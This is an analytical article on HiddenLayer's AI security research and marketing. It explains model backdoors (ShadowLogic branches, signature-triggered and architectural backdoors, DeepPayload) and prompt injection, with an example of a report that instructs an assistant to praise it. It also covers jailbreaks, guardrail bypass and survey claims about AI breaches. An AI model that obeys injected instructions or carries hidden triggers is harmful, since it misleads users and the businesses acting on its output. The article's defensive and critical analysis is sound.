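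### "Undetectable" backdoors

ShadowLogic backdoors appear to be detectable, although Wickens and colleagues close with a warning about "undetectable backdoors". When they opened the altered ResNet in Netron, a program for viewing model graphs, the added branches were plainly visible beside the original model. HiddenLayer also says its ModelScanner product detects ShadowLogic.

It would be fairer to call these backdoors easy to overlook. Childress and colleagues cite a study in which only 37% of professional reviewers noticed a branch that researchers had added to a model. Schulz and colleagues went on to disguise the trigger check as ordinary operations, but they also say that comparing a model's graph with a stored copy of the original takes little effort and gives early warning of tampering. This works well if the company has a clean original, but it doesn't work if the attacker was the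 first to publish the model.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines "undetectable" more strictly, to mean that no efficient method can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. This is much harder to achieve when the person checking can read the whole model than when they can only send queries.

Like ShadowLogic, their first method adds a branch to the model, and it works on any existing classifier. The branch checks the input for a *digital signature*, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. A person who can only send queries cannot detect the backdoor. Someone who reads the entire model can see the branch, which the researchers did not try to hide, but cannot work out an input that sets off the backdoor. The trigger word in HiddenLayer's altered Phi-3 is less protected,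 because the graph has to contain the word to look for it.

Their second method does fool a person who can read everything, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers that training starts from and adds no branch. The proof applies to simple networks with a single hidden layer, so it does not cover models like ResNet or Phi-3, nor does it cover ShadowLogic.

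Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that attackers who can only poison the training data cannot get this kind of secrecy. If mislabelled examples are enough to teach a model the rule for recognising triggers, a defender with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the rule too. The result does not apply to an attacker who edits the model directly, as in ShadowLogic. Such an attacker could in principle use a signature check, and the defender would then find the branch but never learn what triggers it. But an unexplained branch is reason enough for a company to reject a downloaded file.

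### Earlier backdoors in a model's structure

HiddenLayer called ShadowLogic a "groundbreaking discovery" in its launch statement. Wickens and colleagues describe it more soberly as a novel method and contrast it with earlier backdoors that required an attacker to train or fine-tune the model. They mistakenly count the work by Goldwasser and colleagues among these. The signature-based method in that work can be applied to a finished classifier without any training data.

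An even closer precedent is *DeepPayload* (Li, Hua and colleagues, January 2021), which added a trigger detector and a conditional branch to finished image models without retraining them. The triggers were real objects in front of a camera. In tests with photographs from 30 users, the backdoor worked 93.5% of the time, slowed the models by less than two milliseconds and reduced accuracy by at most 1.4%. The researchers also examined 116 Android apps and found 54 in which an attacker could easily replace the model with an altered one. Their evaluation was more thorough than HiddenLayer's and came almost four years earlier.

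Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* that such a backdoor can survive retraining from scratch. They built one into the design of an image classifier, triggered by a small checkerboard in the corner of the picture. They then discarded all the weights and trained the model again on a different set of pictures. The checkerboard still reduced the model's accuracy to the level of guessing, while conventional backdoors stopped working after the same retraining. Unlike HiddenLayer's researchers, the team could not choose which wrong answer the model would give, because they did not know what the new weights would be.

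Bober-Irizar and colleagues also called their attack a new class, but they named the two earlier papers they had found, by Goldwasser's group and Li's group. Wickens and colleagues mention neither Li's group nor Bober-Irizar's. A year later, Schulz and colleagues reviewed earlier backdoors in computational graphs and gave two examples, both HiddenLayer's own.

Adding a hidden branch to a finished model was therefore not new in 2024, but HiddenLayer's researchers took the idea beyond the image models that Li's group had used. A language model produces its reply one piece at a time, so the branch in Phi-3 had to keep working after the trigger word had passed, a problem that does not arise when a model labels a single picture.

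## Prompt injection and the case put to companies

An attacker has to alter a model's file to plant a ShadowLogic backdoor. Attacking a language model can be easier, because anyone who can add to its input can try to give it instructions.

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant to summarise a supplier's report, and the supplier has written in it that any summary should call the report excellent. A human reader would find that sentence odd and ignore it, but the assistant may follow it and tell the manager that the report is excellent. This is *prompt injection*, in which a language model follows an instruction hidden in text it was only supposed to process. It works because the model receives the manager's request and the supplier's report as one stream of text, and has no reliable way to tell which instructions it should follow.

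A *jailbreak* is a prompt that makes a language model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The person typing is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in a prompt injection. The injected request may also be harmless in itself, such as a request to praise a report, and no developer would train a model to refuse that.

In April 2025, HiddenLayer's researchers reported a single jailbreak that they said worked on models from several competing companies. If so, the weakness probably comes from something those models have in common, and no one company could fix it for the rest. More recently, HiddenLayer's *Innovation Hub* has listed flaws in Vibe, a coding assistant from the French developer Mistral, that could let commands run without the user's required approval.

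Developers try to stop prompt injection with *guardrails*, filters that check what goes into a model and what comes out. HiddenLayer's *AI Threat Landscape 2026* (2026) says that attackers routinely bypass guardrails or attack them directly, and that customers therefore need monitoring as well, which the company sells. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which has nothing to sell, also warned in December 2025 that it may never be possible to prevent prompt injection completely, and advised developers to limit the damage a successful attack can do. That warning applies to HiddenLayer's product too, because a monitor that reads text for signs of an injected instruction faces much the same problem as a guardrail.

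### "Inference is still inference"

Many companies now use *agents*, language models connected to tools that let them send emails, run code or make payments. Sestito told TechCrunch in September 2026 that "inference is still inference". He meant that older models, language models and agents all take an input and return an output, so they need the same kind of protection. The argument could be right, but it also suits HiddenLayer, which started out protecting fraud detectors and now wants to sell protection for agents.

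Much of what applies to the bank's fraud detector also applies to an agent that handles the bank's invoices. An attacker can probe either one with repeated queries, or tamper with its file before the bank installs it. The bank can put a monitor between either model and the outside world without changing the model.

A card thief has to make purchases, and the monitor can look for a pattern in them. But someone attacking the invoice agent can send a single invoice containing an instruction and wait for an employee to ask the agent to process the day's post. There is no run of strange queries, and the request comes from an honest employee's account, so the monitor has to detect the attack from the text of one document.

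This also weakens one of HiddenLayer's selling points from 2023, that its monitoring did not need the customer's raw data. A monitor can look for patterns in a fraud detector's numbers without knowing what they stand for, but it has to read an invoice to find an instruction in it. The software might do this on the customer's own computers, so that HiddenLayer never sees the document, but the customer still has to let a security product read everything the agent reads.

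The biggest difference is what the output can do. A fraud detector returns a probability, and its worst mistakes are approving a theft or blocking an honest customer. An agent's output may be a payment. Two banks could run the same agent and receive the same doctored invoice, but one lets the agent draft payments for an employee to approve, while the other lets it pay suppliers directly. The model makes the same mistake at both banks, but the first has a good chance of catching it before any money leaves. The first bank's limit on what the agent may do would help even if every filter failed.

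According to a summary on the website of Palo Alto Networks, the research firm Gartner predicts in its *Emerging Tech Impact Radar* that more than half of successful attacks on agents through 2029 will exploit weak access controls, with prompt injection as the way in. Palo Alto Networks, like HiddenLayer, sells AI security.

HiddenLayer has adapted its own products for AI agents. Its Agent Harness Security, made for coding agents, can remove secrets such as passwords and block unsafe commands, according to AI Engineer's *HiddenLayer*, a company profile. A fraud detector wouldn't need that second protection, because it doesn't run commands. The flaws in Mistral's Vibe also involved an agent's ability to run commands. They were in the ordinary code that decides whether a command needs approval, so they could have existed even if the model was sound.

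Zenity, a competitor, makes the opposite pitch. It raised $125 million in August 2026 to secure "AI agents, not models" (Dina, 2026, *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*). Dina cites OpenAI's own agents as evidence that letting agents act is dangerous, and this danger doesn't require an outside attacker. The emphasis varies even within HiddenLayer, where Marta Janus, a principal researcher, said in March 2026 that agents "fundamentally" change the threat model.

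Sestito would probably not disagree with Janus. He said in the same press release that agents with more authority can do more damage. His slogan makes sense as advice on where to put a monitor, but a company would be wrong to conclude from it that an agent needs only what a fraud detector needs.

### The pitch to security chiefs

Sestito's case to companies dates from his two podcast interviews in 2023. He was speaking mainly to chief information security officers, the executives responsible for protecting a company's computers and data, and had to explain why they had heard so little about attacks on AI.

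As part of his answer, Sestito told Sales Bluebird that attacks on AI are more like the threats of the early 2000s than like *ransomware*, malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment. Victims notice ransomware because their files stop opening and they get a ransom note. In the early 2000s, security staff had to search for intruders who were trying to stay hidden, for instance with *rootkits*, programs that conceal other malware. Sestito said security staff have since got out of the habit of looking.

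The comparison works well for some attacks. A bank loses no files when somebody copies its fraud model, and a backdoor does nothing until the trigger appears. It works less well for evasion, since a bank that approves stolen cards will soon hear from the cardholders. The bank may not realise somebody was deliberately probing its model, but it will know it is losing money. It is also easy to notice when an agent deletes files or pays the wrong supplier.

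He also argued that data scientists should be able to build models without worrying about security, and that security staff should be able to protect models without learning data science. HiddenLayer's product was meant to connect the two groups, and it sent its alerts to the monitoring tools that security teams already used.

This is sensible for everyday work, since few people are good at both jobs, but it is less convincing when something goes wrong. At Cylance, Sestito's department covered both data science and threat research, and the repair involved changing the model. A security analyst can learn from an alert that somebody is evading the fraud detector, but usually needs a data scientist to make the detector harder to evade. Agents involve a third group, the developers who decide what an agent may do, and their choices are also security decisions.

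About 80% of HiddenLayer's customer contacts in 2023 worked in security. Sestito expected that share to grow. He compared the trend to the move to cloud computing, where software teams made the early decisions and security chiefs later took over the budget for protection.

The interviews were part of the sales effort. Near the end of his Sales Bluebird interview, Sestito asked the host, Andrew Monaghan, how to sell in a completely new category. Monaghan told him to "evangelize a problem" instead of the company, to spend 98% of the time on the challenges, and to appear on as many podcasts as possible. He added that the aim was to educate people, not to frighten them. This is not improper, and the problem can be real even if talking about it is good marketing, but listeners should expect such interviews to dwell on the threat.

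Some of the language went beyond education. BetaNews' *77 percent of companies have seen breaches in their AI* quotes Sestito calling AI "the most vulnerable technology ever to be deployed in production systems", a claim that would be hard to test. The venture capital firm Foundation Capital introduced a conversation with him by saying, in its own words, that he explains why data poisoning is among "the most urgent threats facing humanity".

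### Are attacks on AI widespread?

The host of Genealogy of Cybersecurity asked whether MITRE, which catalogues attacks on AI, was getting excited about a future problem. Sestito replied that attacks were already happening and said "with absolute confidence" that they were "pretty widespread". On Sales Bluebird, he said he thought AI was now the easiest way into an organisation.

He supported the first claim by saying that HiddenLayer was helping customers who had suffered attacks and that anyone could download the tools. He said public cases were lacking because many companies did not know they had been attacked, and those that did had no major obligation to tell anyone.

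The customers' cases are the best of this evidence, but Sestito did not say how many there were or describe any in detail. They are also a poor guide to how common attacks are, because the companies most likely to call a security firm are those that suspect an attack, as HiddenLayer's first paying customer did. Free tools make attacks easier to attempt, but we can't infer from the number of tools how many people use them.

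His explanation for the lack of public reports is plausible, but it is hard to use as evidence because there would be few reports whether attacks were common but hidden or simply rare. A better test would be for a vendor to monitor a large, varied group of companies, including many that suspected nothing, and publish how many attacks it found. HiddenLayer now has enough customers to attempt this kind of study, though it would have to confirm that its alerts were real attacks.

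The claim that AI is the easiest way into an organisation is weaker. Most of the attacks Sestito described in 2023 do not get anyone inside. A thief who copies a model or gets a purchase approved is still outside the company's network. A malicious model file can let an attacker in, and an agent with access to internal systems now can too, but Sestito did not compare these with ordinary methods such as stolen passwords. Mandiant, the Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, writes in *AI risk and resilience* (2026) that the most pressing problems are "rarely" attacks specific to AI, such as model theft, and more often basic ones. Google also sells security, and Mandiant's investigators would tend to miss attacks that nobody notices. But they see a great many break-ins, and if AI were the easiest route, they ought to see it used often.

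Sestito made a stronger case about disclosure. He said that American rules required companies to report data stolen from a network or database, but had not caught up with cases where somebody inferred the same data from a model's answers. He thought Britain was slightly ahead. A few months later, in July 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted a rule requiring listed companies to report a serious cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. The rule could cover a costly attack on an AI system. It is less clear whether it covers a competitor copying a model through ordinary queries, which the company might never notice and so could not report.

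Sestito said in 2023 that HiddenLayer was working with agencies on what companies should have to disclose. In February 2024 the company sent comments to NIST, the American standards agency, on carrying out a presidential order on AI. The comments open with the 2019 attack on Cylance (HiddenLayer, 2024). Stricter disclosure rules would probably bring the company more customers, but they would also produce the independent data that is missing from this argument.

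### What HiddenLayer's surveys measure

Since 2024 HiddenLayer has published a yearly survey of people who run security, data science or IT at large organisations. Its headline figures would settle the question in Sestito's favour if readers could take them at face value.

| Published | People surveyed | Main figure on breaches |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 150 | 77% had identified a breach of their AI in the past year |
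| 2025 | 250 | 74% definitely knew of a breach in 2024, "up from 67%" |
| 2026 | 250 | 31% did not know whether they had had one |

The first two rows are inconsistent. BetaNews reported 77% for the first survey, but a year later HiddenLayer gave the earlier figure as 67%. (The press release for the second survey is dated March 2024, evidently a mistake for 2025.) Perhaps 67% were certain and another 10% were less so. The discrepancy matters because HiddenLayer presented the second survey's 74% as "an increase in AI attacks", but it would be a decrease from 77%. With samples this small, even a rise from 67% to 74% could easily be chance.

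A larger problem is that none of the press releases defines "breach". It might mean that somebody stole a model, or that an employee pasted a confidential document into a chatbot. The 2025 survey gives a reason to suspect a broad meaning. According to HiddenLayer's summary, only 32% of the organisations used any technology to monitor or defend their AI, and only 16% had tested their models by attacking them. Yet 74% were sure they had had a breach, so at least 42% of all the organisations were sure without using any such technology. Sestito argues that companies without it seldom notice attacks. Either the attacks are easier to notice than he says, or many of these breaches were not the hidden kind he has in mind.

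The causes respondents gave raise a similar doubt. In 2025, 45% of respondents identified breaches from malware in models downloaded from public repositories. That is very hard to reconcile with how rarely Ali and Case found malicious models on Hugging Face. In the 2026 survey, the leading cause, at 35%, was malware in public "model and code repositories". This broader wording includes ordinary software packages, where malware is an old problem unrelated to AI models.

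The press release from HiddenLayer (2026) gives no overall breach rate. If 31% did not know whether they had had a breach, at most 69% can have been sure of one, which is lower than the year before. According to the release, one in eight reported breaches involved agents. Of the 250 organisations, 69% is about 172, so if each reported one breach, the finding about agents rests on at most 21 or 22 cases. The number of participants is also uncertain, because HiddenLayer's web page for the same report mentions research from more than 500 security professionals. The larger number may include people interviewed or surveyed separately.

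One result does support Sestito. In 2026, 53% of respondents admitted that they had withheld reports of a breach for fear of a backlash, up from 45% in the previous survey who said they had kept quiet out of concern for their reputation. The two questions may have differed, but companies evidently do keep some incidents to themselves. The 2026 survey also found that 85% favoured mandatory disclosure.

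Other surveys give lower figures. Palo Alto Networks advertises Gartner's *GMs*, a report on the AI security market, with the finding that 32% of respondents had experienced a "major or minor" attack through the prompt of an AI application. The question is narrower than HiddenLayer's, and the figure may include failed attacks. It suggests that attempts at prompt injection or jailbreaking are fairly common, but provides little evidence about theft, poisoning or backdoors.

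### Funding and the 2023 forecast

Sestito predicted on Sales Bluebird in April 2023 that within a year security chiefs would buy protection for AI "just like any other security solution". HiddenLayer had launched with $6 million, and in September 2023 it raised another $50 million in a round led by Microsoft's venture fund M12 and Moore Strategic Ventures, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI cybersecurity startup HiddenLayer raises $50M* (2023). In September 2026 it raised $100 million more in a round led by Delta-v Capital.

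HiddenLayer (2026) announced that its annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of its current subscriptions, had grown more than tenfold in a year and that it had signed more than 50 new customers. One customer, which it does not name, develops leading AI models with over 700 million weekly users. According to SiliconANGLE's *As AI security concerns rise, HiddenLayer raises $100M and Huskeys bags $27M* (2026), Sestito told TechCrunch that recurring revenue was now in the tens of millions of dollars.

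These figures count against the forecast. If revenue is below $100 million after growing more than tenfold, it was below $10 million in 2025. That is low for the self-described pioneer of a product that security chiefs were supposed to be buying routinely by spring 2024. It is consistent with Gartner's estimate that under 10% of enterprises used an AI security platform in 2025. HiddenLayer's surveys also suggest that security chiefs had not simply taken over AI security, as Sestito had expected them to. In 2026, 73% of respondents reported internal conflict over who should own it. The year before, 76% had reported a debate about the question.

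He was early, though, and right about the direction. Gartner (2026) expects companies to spend $2.8 billion on securing AI in 2026, 83% more than in 2025, and $4.8 billion in 2027. The forecast covers much more than HiddenLayer's line of business; for example, it includes software that controls how employees use AI.

Mark Hatfield of Ten Eleven Ventures, which has backed HiddenLayer since its launch, sees the growth as proof of the danger. "Enterprises don't shift budgets at this pace unless a problem is urgent," he said in the funding announcement. But companies also buy security out of fear or because a customer or auditor asks for it. The sales show that HiddenLayer has persuaded many more buyers than it had a year ago. Much of what it now sells is protection for agents, which Sestito did not mention in either 2023 interview.
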